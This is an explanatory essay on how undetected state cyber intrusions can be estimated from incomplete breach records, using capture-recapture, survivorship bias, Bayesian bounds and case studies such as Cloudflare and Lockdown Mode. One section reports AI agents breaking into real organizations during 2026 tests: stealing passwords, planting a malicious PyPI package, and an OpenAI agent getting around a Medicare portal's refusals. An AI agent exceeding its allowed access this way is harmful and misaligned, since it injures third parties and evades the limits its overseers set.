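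Companies commonly keep logs of network activity for 90 days. Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026* that when an intruder has been inside for more than a year, the evidence of the break-in is gone. Investigators may then date the break-in too late or be unable to date it at all, so the statistics understate the length of the longest intrusions or leave them out. Attackers also favor devices such as routers, which usually can't run the software companies use to detect intruders, and some attackers delete logs.

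Ransom gangs lower the overall median dwell time because they want the victim to know about the intrusion and usually announce themselves after a short stay. A median that combines their intrusions with espionage describes neither very well.

A change in the median dwell time is also hard to interpret. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, thinks the rise from 11 to 14 days likely reflects attackers who are better at evading defenses. But the same rise would occur if defenders got better at finding old intrusions, since each spy they find after a year adds a long dwell time to the data. Both explanations fit Mandiant's findings that espionage groups' share of the attackers it observed rose from 8 to 16 percent in 2025 and that more victims found the intrusion themselves.

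How the victims found out is more revealing than how long it took:

| Who first told the victim, in 2025 | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Almost half of the victims in the table learned of the intrusion from somebody else. A spy won't send a ransom note, so the victim has to notice the intrusion or hear about it from an outsider. The 34 percent who heard from an outsider had missed the intruder until then, and they were lucky that the outsider knew. Other victims must have missed the intruder too and never been warned. They don't hire Mandiant, so they are not in the table, and we can't tell from it how many there are.

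### Estimating what two lists both missed

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If a third of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a third of all the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, can in principle also estimate the total number of hacking groups from two independent lists of known groups, including groups that appear on neither list.

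Take an intelligence agency's list of 45 groups and a public list of 100, with 30 groups on both. (The 45 echoes Territorial Dispute, but the other numbers are invented.) The public list contains 30 of the agency's 45 groups, or two thirds. If it also contains two thirds of all groups, then 100 is two thirds of the total, and the total is 150. As a formula:

total ≈ (groups on list A × groups on list B) / groups on both = 45 × 100 / 30 = 150

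Together the lists contain 45 + 100 − 30 = 115 different groups. That leaves an estimated 35 that neither the agency nor the public has found.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a group no more likely to be on the other. This is often roughly true of fish, but hacking groups differ widely in how careful they are, and a noisy group that reuses its tools and trips alarms tends to end up on both lists. The next table keeps the same two lists but supposes that there are really 350 groups, 50 noisy and 300 quiet.

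| | Real number | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy groups | 50 | 35 | 40 | 28 | 35 × 40 / 28 = 50 |
| Quiet groups | 300 | 10 | 60 | 2 | 10 × 60 / 2 = 300 |
| All groups | 350 | 45 | 100 | 30 | 45 × 100 / 30 = 150 |

The formula works within each row of similar groups but is far off when the rows are combined. Most of the agency's 45 groups are noisy, and the public list tends to include noisy groups. The public list therefore appears to cover two thirds of all groups, although it includes only a fifth of the quiet ones. The formula estimates that 35 groups are on neither list, but the true number is 235, and nearly all of them are quiet, as a top-tier state attacker presumably tries to be.

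Stuxnet shows how one event can put an attacker on both lists. A former intelligence official told The Intercept that Territorial Dispute added its Stuxnet signatures in 2010, after the worm began to spread out of control. The same spread led to the worm's public discovery.

An analyst could try to correct the estimate by first sorting the groups into noisy and quiet, as in the table, but the estimate of 300 quiet groups depends on just two that appear on both lists. If the analyst missed one of those matches, the estimate would double to 600.

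Failing to recognize that a group appears on both lists raises the estimate, and with the real NSA list this would be the bigger problem. If researchers could recognize only five of the 30 shared groups, the formula would give 45 × 100 / 5 = 900. The estimate also rises when the lists' compilers look in different places. A Chinese firm that tracks hackers targeting China and an American firm that protects American customers may list few of the same groups because they have different clients.

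If the matching is reliable and both lists are more likely to include groups that are easy to detect, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. It leaves out any group so careful that it could not have appeared on either list. It also counts groups rather than intrusions, and one group may have carried out a single intrusion or thousands.

### When the intruder's side reports the break-in

In 2026 several AI companies found that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into real organizations by mistake. These cases are unusual because the news came from the intruder's side, so an intrusion could become known even if the victim had never noticed it.

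After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had got into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own security tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Six of these runs had led to break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April. The models' task was to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

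- In four runs, one model attacked a real company that had the same web address as the fictional one. It took passwords and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Another model published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, a public library of code. The package ran on 15 real systems, including a scanner at a security company, and the model used login details stolen from the scanner to get further into that company's network. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour.
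- A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application with well-known techniques.

Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, also reports two. Anthropic later says in its account that the affected organizations had not detected the activity, which would make three. Two is the safer figure because Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organization when it published.

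*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May during a test that Irregular was also running. The model guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public code repository in the other two, according to the article. Google says it contacted the companies, but neither this article nor Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* says whether any of them had already noticed the break-ins.

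Google learned of the break-ins in late July but disclosed them only after journalists asked in September. It argued that they had done no damage and compared them to a bug bounty, in which a company pays friendly hackers to report flaws. Even this unusual source of evidence is therefore incomplete, because the intruder's side also chooses what to publish.

In the Australian case, which was not a security test, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance program, in June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened non-public files as well as public ones. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government heard nothing from OpenAI until 10 September, at least ten weeks later, and that an investigation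 will examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the intrusion. The defense minister said the portal held totals on the use of health care, not patients' records. The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent found a way around the refusals, and nobody on the government's side acted on them.

| Intruder | Victims | Had they noticed before being told? |
|---|---|---|
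| Anthropic's models, from April 2026 | 3 organizations | Two had not; the third was still out of reach at publication |
| Google's model, May 2026 | 3 companies | Not reported |
| OpenAI's agent, June 2026 | Medicare statistics portal | No |

The victim missed the intrusion in all three cases with a clear answer, but three is a very small sample. If each victim had a 50 percent chance of noticing, all three would still miss the intruder one time in eight. If the chance were 63 percent, all three would miss the intruder about one time in 20. The cases are therefore evidence against the idea that victims nearly always notice, but we can conclude little else from them.

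The victims also had at most about 118 days to find the intruder themselves, because the earliest break-in in Anthropic's case was in April and they heard about it in late July. Half of the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated took longer than that to discover, so some of these victims might have found the intruder later without help.

State espionage differs from these incidents in two ways, one that makes detection more likely and one that makes it less likely. The Anthropic and Google models mostly got in through weak passwords, exposed login details and other basic mistakes, and an organization that makes such mistakes is probably also bad at noticing intruders. A hardened network should be better at it. But most of the models treated their targets as part of an exercise and had little reason to hide, whereas a state service works hard to stay hidden.

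## What does a successful defense leave behind as evidence?

A successful defense usually leaves nothing to announce. A filter deletes an email or a login page rejects a stolen password, and the only trace is a log entry that the company deletes a few months later. Under the American rule on serious incidents, a listed company rarely has to announce a failed attack, because investors lose nothing by it. Reporters have no story, and a company that describes what worked may help the next attacker.

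It is also harder to tell who was behind an attack that failed early. Investigators identify a state group largely from what it does after getting in, including the tools it installs, the servers those tools contact, and the files it looks for. An attacker who fails at the login page reveals little of this, so a company may repel a foreign intelligence service and log the attack as ordinary phishing. If the same service gets in a month later and stays for half a year, investigators have much more evidence, and the case may enter the public record as a state breach.

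This biases the record toward attackers, but how much that matters depends on what we count. If a state fails nine times against a company and gets in on the tenth attempt, the company still didn't keep it out, even if the record omits the nine failures. For the claim that nobody can keep a state out, the most important missing cases are the campaigns that states abandoned. Even the defender can't easily recognize these, because an attacker who has given up looks the same as one who has become harder to detect.

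### Wald's missing bombers

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging by the cases that survived while the failures are out of sight. The usual illustration is about American bombers in the Second World War. In the popular version, the military wants to put armor where returning bombers have the most bullet holes, but the mathematician Abraham Wald tells it to armor the engines because planes hit there never came back.

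*The Legend of Abraham Wald*, by Casselman, explains that much of this scene is reconstruction. Wald did work on aircraft damage for a wartime research group at Columbia University. Around 1943 he wrote eight memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). They are very technical, only one compares different parts of a plane, and none advises where to put armor. But Casselman later found that he had been too skeptical, because Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis had written that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald devised ways to estimate how vulnerable each part really was.

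One of Wald's examples shows how he estimated what had happened to the missing planes. Of 400 bombers on a mission, 380 return, 60 of them with hits. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down the other 20, so 80 planes took at least one hit. For simplicity, suppose that a plane has the same chance *q* of surviving each hit.

Now imagine that the enemy had fired dummy bullets, which mark a plane without harming it. Of the planes with exactly two marks, a share of *q* × *q* would have survived two real hits. The 20 planes that returned with two hits therefore represent 20/*q*² planes. Doing the same for every number of hits has to account for all 80 planes:

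32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.85, so each hit had about a 15 percent chance of bringing the plane down. The first hit would then have downed about 15 percent of the 80 planes, or 12, and the later losses follow in the same way:

| Number of hits | Planes that returned with this many | Estimated planes that this hit brought down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 0 |
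| 1 | 32 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |

Somebody who inspected only the returning planes would count 102 hits, none of them fatal, and might conclude that the bombers were bulletproof.

Security success stories are subject to survivorship bias. A company that has stayed safe publishes an article about how it did so, and readers credit the methods in the article. Other companies may have used the same methods and been breached anyway, but they are less likely to write about it, and some don't know they were breached. A list of famous breaches has the opposite gap, because it doesn't record how many companies stayed safe.

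Wald could account for the missing planes because he knew that 400 had taken off, but nobody outside the attacking service knows how many operations it launched. Wald also assumed, on what Wallis called good evidence, that hits were spread evenly over the planes. Hackers aim for weak points, so we might learn little about one company even from a complete count of the attacks on another.

### What a clean record can mean

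An organization with no known breach will tend to credit its defenses, but there are two other explanations. Different observations would support each of the three:

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No state seriously attacked | Logs that contain only routine scanning and mass phishing; no attacks on similar organizations | Blocked attempts by a known state group; the organization's name on an attacker's list of targets |
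| A state attacked and the defenses held | Records of an attempt that got some way and stopped, while the same attacker got into other organizations | Stolen files that turn up elsewhere |
| A state got in and nobody noticed | A warning from an outsider; old malware that turns up in a later search | A thorough search by outsiders, with logs that go back far enough; alarms that also catch authorized test attacks |

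Even a very good search that finds nothing can only lower the probability that a breach happened, although a single find can prove one. An undetected breach therefore always remains possible, and it is hardest to rule out for the most careful attackers. An organization may have good evidence that it has held off criminal gangs for years but no evidence about how it would do against a top-priority state operation. Years without a known breach can be used to calculate an upper limit on how often breaches happen, but only if the organization would have noticed them.

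### Phishing and security keys

On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages within one minute. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, at a web address that the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Cloudflare (2022) describes what happened next:

1. Three employees entered their user names and passwords, and the fake page passed these on to the attacker at once.
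2. The page then asked for the temporary code that many companies use as a second check. The attacker could have typed such a code into the real login page before it expired.
3. Cloudflare doesn't use such codes. Its employees log in with a security key, a small device that responds only to the web address it is registered with. A fake page therefore gets nothing from the key that would work on the real one.
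4. The attacker tried the three correct passwords on the real page and failed.

Employees noticed the attack before any automated system detected it, and they began reporting the messages within about a minute. The automatic filter was too slow to stop some employees from clicking.

The attacker had everything needed to log in to Cloudflare except the security keys, which is good evidence that the keys worked. As a rough comparison, a very similar attack on the communications company Twilio succeeded at around the same time. Cloudflare does not describe Twilio's defenses, so we can't be sure that the keys made the difference. The account is also Cloudflare's own, and the company sells some of the products it credits.

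Cloudflare published its account of this successful defense on 9 August, the day after Twilio disclosed its breach. Without Twilio's announcement, Cloudflare might not have made the story public.

Cloudflare describes the attacker as skilled but names nobody and does not suggest that a state was involved. The case shows what one defense can do against good phishing, which states also use, but not that Cloudflare kept out a state.

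Google's result covers far more people in much less detail. The company told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017, when it began to require security keys. Its claim was "no reported or confirmed account takeovers", which does not rule out takeovers that nobody found. Sophos News' *Google hasn't suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* (2018) points out that all of these employees would be prized targets. It is hard to believe that no state tried to phish any of them in about 18 months, especially after Operation Aurora, so a lack of attacks probably does not explain the result. But Google did not say how many attempts there were or who made them.

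Cloudflare wrote in 2022 that it too had seen no successful phishing since it introduced security keys. Two companies reporting the same result is stronger evidence than one, though both chose to report it. The claim is also narrow, because security keys protect logins and an attacker can get in another way.

### An intruder who got part of the way

*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, is Cloudflare's account of its November 2023 breach. In October, an attacker had broken into Okta, which runs Cloudflare's login system, and obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare replaced thousands of credentials but missed an access token and the credentials for three accounts used by software rather than people, because it mistakenly believed they were unused.

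The intruder began probing Cloudflare's systems on 14 November and got into its internal wiki and bug database the next day. On 16 November they created a user account that looked like a normal employee's. On 22 November they installed Sliver, a widely available program for controlling a computer remotely.

By the end, the intruder had opened 202 of Cloudflare's 194,100 wiki pages and viewed 120 of its 11,904 code repositories. The intruder had packed 76 of the repositories for download, and Cloudflare chose to assume they had been stolen. Those 76 mostly concerned backups, remote access and how the company runs its global network. Cloudflare believes the intruder wanted lasting access to that network.

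The intruder tried and failed to reach other systems, including a server that controlled equipment in a new data center in São Paulo. The company credits its access rules, firewalls and security keys.

An automated alert went off at Cloudflare at 16:00 on 23 November, two minutes after an intruder gave a stolen account administrator rights. Staff shut the account down 35 minutes later, and the last sign of the intruder came the next morning. But the intruder had already been inside for eight days when the alert went off. On 20 November, Cloudflare could have said in good faith that its defenses had held.

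Whether Cloudflare's defense succeeded depends on what the company meant to protect. If that was only customer data and the global network, the intrusion never became a breach, but it did if the source code counted too. Prince and colleagues write that Cloudflare has long considered its code less precious than a company that sells software would. That may well be true, but a victim that decides after the event which systems mattered can describe many breaches as successful defenses.

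Cloudflare's account is unusually well supported for one that comes from the defender. The security firm CrowdStrike investigated independently and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. Cloudflare also replaced more than 5,000 credentials and sent the São Paulo equipment back to its manufacturers, who found nothing. It says that a state was likely responsible, without naming one. The account doesn't establish that the attacker was a top-tier service, let alone that the operation was a top priority. Much weaker attackers could also use leftover credentials and a public tool, although a strong one would use them too.

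### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that Apple introduced in 2022 for people who expect sophisticated attacks on their devices. It blocks most message attachments and turns off some web technologies, since spyware often gets in through them. Commercial spyware, such as the Pegasus program that NSO Group sells to governments, is also called mercenary spyware. In March 2026 Apple said it was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" on a device with the mode on, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says No iPhone in Lockdown Mode Has Ever Been Hacked* (2026).

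The claim about Lockdown Mode is stronger than Google's because outsiders also look for these infections. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, the head of Amnesty International's security lab, also knows of no infection with the mode on, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked*. Such labs do find Pegasus on other phones. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reports an infection from the previous winter, which researchers confirmed after Apple had warned the phone's owner. If infections in Lockdown Mode were common, somebody would probably have found one.

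Failed attacks can also leave evidence. Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* (2023) describes three ways NSO infected iPhones in 2022 without the owner tapping anything. One, PWNYOURHOME, triggered notifications on phones in Lockdown Mode, so the owners could see that somebody had tried. Later the notifications stopped, although the researchers had no sign that NSO had stopped using the method. The passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Citizen Lab Finds Three New Exploit Chains Used by NSO Group* suggests NSO may have found a way to avoid them. The researchers still saw no successful infection of a phone in Lockdown Mode, but they had lost their best evidence that the mode was stopping attacks.

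Some attackers give up when they detect a defense. Google examined an iPhone attack kit named Coruna, which contains five complete sets of exploits. The kit checks whether a phone is in Lockdown Mode and quits if it is. This is good for the phone's owner, but because the exploits never run, the case doesn't show whether Lockdown Mode would have stopped them. The kit's makers may have known the exploits would fail, or they may have wanted to avoid cautious people who might send their phones to a laboratory.

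In November 2026 the security company Calif published a video in which it appears to jailbreak an iPhone (remove its built-in restrictions) with Lockdown Mode on. Cybernews' *Apple's Lockdown Mode faces fresh scrutiny after iPhone jailbreak video* reports that the attack used a malicious PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's file-sharing system for nearby devices. BGR's *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* adds that the owner has to accept the file, which makes the attack much less useful to a spy. Calif has not published the details, so outsiders can't verify the attack.

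The video does not contradict Apple's statement, because a demonstration is not a mercenary attack. But if the video is genuine, somebody could get past the mode despite its clean record.

It would help to know how many people attacked with spyware had Lockdown Mode on, and how many of their phones were infected anyway. In October 2026 Apple warned iPhone users in 110 countries that they might be targets, but it did not confirm whether attackers had got into any device, according to TechSpot's *Apple is warning iPhone users in 110 countries about mercenary spyware* (2026). After an earlier round of warnings that August, John Scott-Railton said in Citizen Lab's *'Unprecedented' Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) that there is a "huge notification iceberg" the public will never learn about.

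The attackers here are often states, or at least sell to states. But Apple's claim covers only spyware that governments buy, not the tools a top-tier intelligence service can develop itself.

### Are defenders gaining?

Individual cases can't show whether defense is improving overall. Jason Healey of Columbia University has tried to measure this across many organizations. A scale in CSIAC's *Is Defense Winning* (2024) runs from attacker supremacy, where even advanced defenders struggle to stop basic attacks, to defender supremacy, where attackers struggle to achieve even simple goals against poorly resourced organizations.

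Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, use only existing statistics, which they sort into three groups: threat (how hard attackers have to work), vulnerability (how many flaws they can use) and consequence (how much harm they do). For each group, they ask what we would expect to see if defenders were gaining. Healey wrote in an email quoted in Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* that trends matter more than specifics, and that it is best to start with what security companies already report.

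| Indicator | Change | Why it says little about states |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and remove an intruder (Mandiant) | From over 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen | Spies stay much longer, and the figure omits those nobody finds |
| Time until attackers exploit a newly disclosed flaw (Google) | From 63 days in 2018 to 5 in 2023 | States can also use flaws that nobody has disclosed |
| Applications with none of the best-known serious types of flaw (Veracode) | From 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025 | A patient attacker may need only one flaw |
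| Chance of an incident at companies with revenue above $1 billion (Cyentia) | Down by a third since 2008 | It covers reported incidents of all kinds |

Healey and Jain conclude that threat and vulnerability are improving while consequences remain high. A typical firm is 3.7 times more likely to have an incident than in 2008, and median losses have risen about fifteenfold. The contrast with the largest companies suggests that money and discipline help protect against the ordinary mix of attackers, though differences in what companies report could also explain part of the contrast.

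Some of the threat indicators can be read as signs of either better defense or more capable attackers. Healey and Jain think that attackers exploit new flaws faster because companies now install updates sooner, which forces attackers to hurry, but attackers may also simply have become more efficient. Healey and Jain acknowledge these problems and describe the project as public policy, not science.

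None of their figures separates state attackers from the rest. They list incidents that matter for national security as something to track, but their evidence there is mostly about ransomware, such as the emergencies that followed the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They warn that better defenses may drive the weakest attackers out of business and leave "fewer but fiercer predators". The average could then improve for years while the strongest intelligence services got in as often as before.

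An earlier Lawfare article on Healey's indicators included the question of whether adversaries are working harder for fewer gains. Answering it for a state service would require knowing how much money and effort each operation took and which targets the service abandoned, but the service keeps that information secret.

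## What can be calculated from a list of known breaches?

The length of a list of known breaches depends on how often attackers tried, how often they succeeded, how often anybody noticed and how often the news came out. Multiplying these gives the number of known breaches to expect:

expected known breaches = attempts × success rate × detection probability × disclosure probability

The disclosure probability is the chance that a breach becomes public once somebody has noticed it. A reader of the public record can't separate this from the chance that a breach is noticed, so it is convenient to multiply the two into one number, *d*, the chance that a breach becomes publicly known. If somebody notices half of all breaches, and 40 percent of those become public, *d* is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

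Here are two imaginary attackers who each make 100 attempts:

| | Success rate | Actual breaches | *d* | Expected known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 0.95 | 95 | 0.2 | 19 |
| Attacker B | 0.38 | 38 | 0.5 | 19 |

Attacker A almost always gets in, and attacker B fails more often than not, but the public hears of 19 breaches in both cases. More data would not distinguish them, because after 1,000 attempts each, the list would have about 190 entries for either attacker. A longer list gives a better estimate of the product of success rate and *d*, but does not show what either factor is.

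In practice, the number of attempts is unknown too. If half of all breaches became public, an attacker who made 500 attempts and succeeded in 7.6 percent of them would also leave 19 known breaches.

### A range instead of a single number

When the observed data are compatible with more than one value of a quantity, a researcher can report all of those values as a range. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such a quantity partially identified. The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach of reporting a range, known as partial identification, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces its formal analysis to a 1989 paper of his.

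Suppose a state has attacked 100 organizations, and the public knows that it breached 12 of them but knows nothing about the other 88. The attacker's success rate is 12 percent if all 88 kept it out and 100 percent if none did. The rate could also be anywhere in between, and no statistical technique can narrow that range without further facts or assumptions.

The range is 88 percentage points wide because 88 percent of the outcomes are missing. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied the same logic to the early pandemic. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5 percent of its people. Without assumptions about the untested people, the range of possible infection rates was more than 99 percentage points wide.

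Ranges like this can seem useless. The statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in the 1950s and gave them up because they were often too cautious, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference*. But they do show how much of any more precise estimate comes from its assumptions. In the example of the 100 organizations, various extra facts would narrow the range:

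| What else we know | Possible success rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12–100% | Any of the other 88 may have suffered a breach |
| Reliable searches cleared 30 of the 88 | 12–70% | Only 58 outcomes are still missing |
| Searches cleared 30, but up to a fifth of them missed a breach | 12–76% | Six of the 30 may have suffered a breach after all |
| Reliable searches covered 42 organizations, found the 12 breaches and cleared 30; the other 58 did no worse | 12–29% | 12 of 42 is 29% |
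| At least a quarter of all breaches become public | About 12–48% | 12 known breaches then imply at most about 48 in total |

The assumption in the fourth row narrows the range most, and a similar one has been used in medicine. In early 2020, doctors mostly tested people who had symptoms or had met an infected person, so Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. They also assumed that between 10 and 40 percent of negative results were wrong. Their range for the infection rate in Illinois was then 0.1 to 51.7 percent, which is still wide but much more useful than no estimate.

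The assumption is less reliable for computer networks. A company usually calls in investigators because it has seen something odd, so a breach is more likely there than elsewhere. But a careful spy leaves few signs, and companies that never search may also have the weakest defenses. If so, the unsearched organizations did worse than the searched ones, and the upper limit of 29 percent is wrong. Searching a random sample of the 88 would avoid this problem, but nobody can order the chosen companies to open their networks to investigators.

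The pandemic data also show how misleading a percentage of known cases can be. In Italy, 12.5 percent of people with a confirmed infection had died by 6 April. Manski and Molinari calculated that the death rate among all infected people was between 0.1 and 8.6 percent, so the confirmed-case figure was above the possible range. Similarly, the share of known state breaches that involved a zero-day may be far from the share among all state breaches.

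Every row of the table also relies on knowing that there were 100 targets. We divide the number of breaches by this denominator to get a rate. The usual lists of famous victims don't include a denominator, so we can't calculate even the 12 percent from them.

### What another published success adds

Many readers have read only about attacks that succeeded, so they have the impression that state attackers always get in. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly those reports support that impression. We multiply our prior odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

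Suppose we initially consider the two success rates from before, 95 and 38 percent, equally likely. If somebody published every attempt, whatever its outcome, a randomly chosen case would be a success with probability 0.95 under the first rate and 0.38 under the second, a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.38 = 2.5. After reading about one such success, we should think the higher rate 2.5 times as likely as the lower, which gives it a probability of 71 percent.

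Now suppose that only successful attacks are published. Each published case is then certain to be a success under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is 1 / 1 = 1 and the odds don't change. Under this assumption, the fact that a published attack succeeded is no evidence about whether the success rate is high or low.

The number of published cases can still be informative, but only if we know the number of attempts and *d*. With 100 attempts and a *d* of 0.2, we would expect 19 known breaches at the higher success rate and seven or eight at the lower one. Finding 19 would then favor the higher rate by about 850 to 1. But if *d* could just as well be 0.5 when the success rate is low, we would expect 19 known breaches at either rate, and finding 19 would not favor either one.

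The real record is not quite this extreme, because defenders such as Cloudflare occasionally publish an attack that failed. The next table shows what a single case would be worth if 20 percent of successes and 1 percent of failures became public, compared with the two simpler situations:

| What becomes public | A published success favors the 95% rate by | A published failure favors the 38% rate by |
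|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | 2.5 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 20% of successes and 1% of failures | 1.08 to 1 | 29 to 1 |
| Successes only | 1 to 1 | Never happens |

In the middle row, ten published successful attacks favor the higher rate by only about 2 to 1, which is less than a single success from a complete record would. One published failure is much stronger evidence for the lower rate, because an attacker who nearly always succeeds would hardly ever fail. The exact figures depend on the invented percentages and assume that defenders are equally likely to publish a failed attack whichever rate is true. A published failure also counts only if the attacker was top-tier, which is hard to establish when an attack fails early. Still, a few well-documented failures would tell us more about how often top-tier attackers succeed than another dozen famous breaches would.

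### When there are no known breaches

Surgeons face a similar problem when they estimate the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut by the statistician Hanley, known as the rule of three. If the complication has not occurred in *n* operations, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n* when *n* is greater than 30.

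For smaller numbers of attempts, we can calculate the upper limit on the success rate directly. Suppose an organization has faced 20 independent attempts, any breach would have become known, and none has. If the success rate is *s*, the chance that all 20 attempts fail is (1 − *s*)²⁰. This chance is 5 percent when *s* is about 14 percent and smaller when *s* is higher, so the 95 percent upper limit is about 14 percent.

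If only a quarter of breaches become known, the chance that an attempt leads to a known breach is only 0.25 × *s*. The same calculation limits this product to 14 percent, and *s* itself to 56 percent:

| Share of breaches that become known (*d*) | Upper limit on the success rate after 20 attempts and no known breach | Attempts needed, with no known breach, to bring the limit down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
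| 100% | 14% | 59 |
| 50% | 28% | 119 |
| 25% | 56% | 239 |
| 10% | None | 598 |

In the last row, even an attacker who succeeded every time would have more than a 5 percent chance of leaving no known breach in 20 attempts, so the clean record doesn't rule out any success rate. The right-hand column shows why waiting probably won't prove that a defense works. The most capable states rarely mount their most expensive operations, so a single organization is unlikely to face 59 of them, let alone 239.

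The table also assumes that attempts are independent. If one filter blocks 20 nearly identical phishing emails, that is closer to one failed attempt than to 20.

Detection also has to be independent from one breach to the next. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a company's monitoring catches every breach and a 75 percent chance that it misses every breach. On average, a quarter of breaches would still become known. But the company would have at least a 75 percent chance of a clean record whatever the attacker's success rate, so a clean record couldn't give an upper limit on that rate. Real companies are probably somewhere between this case and full independence, since a company with missing logs tends to miss one intruder after another. The 56 percent in the table is therefore too optimistic for many of them.

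Treating the upper limit as an estimate is also a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that doing so to be on the safe side can backfire in later decisions. Suppose a company is choosing between an old defense, which failed in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and a new one, which has held in all 20. If every breach would have been noticed, the old defense's failure rate is about 10 percent. A manager who uses the upper limit of 14 percent as the new defense's failure rate will keep the old one, even though the new one has never failed.

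A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a description of which success rates seemed plausible before the attempts. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally plausible, then after 20 failed attempts the next one has a 4.5 percent chance of succeeding. Another common prior for expressing ignorance gives 2.4 percent. Winkler and colleagues point out that such supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice, and they prefer a prior based on what is known. For a network, this might include how its defenses are built and how similar networks have fared. The result is only as good as that knowledge, but other people can at least see the assumption and dispute it.

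### How researchers correct the rate

A list of known breaches can mislead if those breaches differ systematically from the unknown ones, which is called a selection effect. If we knew what share of breaches become public, we could correct a breach rate by dividing it by that share. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 3 percent of cyber incidents are publicly reported, so 12 known incidents would imply 400 in total. But according to the same estimate, the share varies with the victim's revenue, its industry and the type of incident, so the 3 percent figure can't be applied to state espionage.

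Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, used differences between American state laws to estimate how many data breaches companies had detected but the public had not heard of. Nearly every state required companies to notify people whose personal data had leaked, but the details varied. The researchers compared the number of publicly reported breaches per company in each state and sector in 2014 and 2015, and calculated how much each legal detail mattered:

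- Where the state's attorney general published the companies' notices, there were 43 percent more reported breaches.
- Where companies also had to inform credit agencies, there were 34 percent more.
- Where companies could stay silent if they judged that customers were unlikely to come to harm, there were 21 percent fewer.

The model predicts that 1,264 breaches would have been reported in 2015 if every state had published the notices, required companies to inform credit agencies and allowed no such exemption. The actual count was 781, so by this estimate about 38 percent of the breaches that stricter laws would have revealed were missing.

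The method assumes that companies in the same sector are equally likely to be breached in every state, which may not be true. The data also list each breach under the state where the company has its headquarters, which may not be where it happened. More importantly for attacks by governments, the method corrects only for breaches that were noticed but not disclosed, not for breaches that nobody noticed.

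Bellert, Günster and Kozbur (2026), in *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime*, try to separate the number of crimes from the chance that the police hear of them. An incident appears in police records only if it happens and the company reports it, so the records alone give only the product of two probabilities. They therefore look for events that should affect one probability but not the other. Their candidates include the pandemic and the Russian attack on Ukraine for the number of crimes, and changes in regulation and similar measures for reporting. If recorded incidents rise after a change that affects only reporting, the size of the rise gives some information about how many incidents went unreported before.

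The researchers' preliminary results cover companies in two Swiss cantons. In St. Gallen, 0.03 percent of companies reported a cybercrime to the police in an average month, while the researchers estimate that between 9.8 and 17.9 percent suffered one. In Zug, the reported rate was 0.01 percent and the estimate was 2.4 to 10.8 percent. By these estimates, more than 99 percent of incidents in both cantons are missing from police records.

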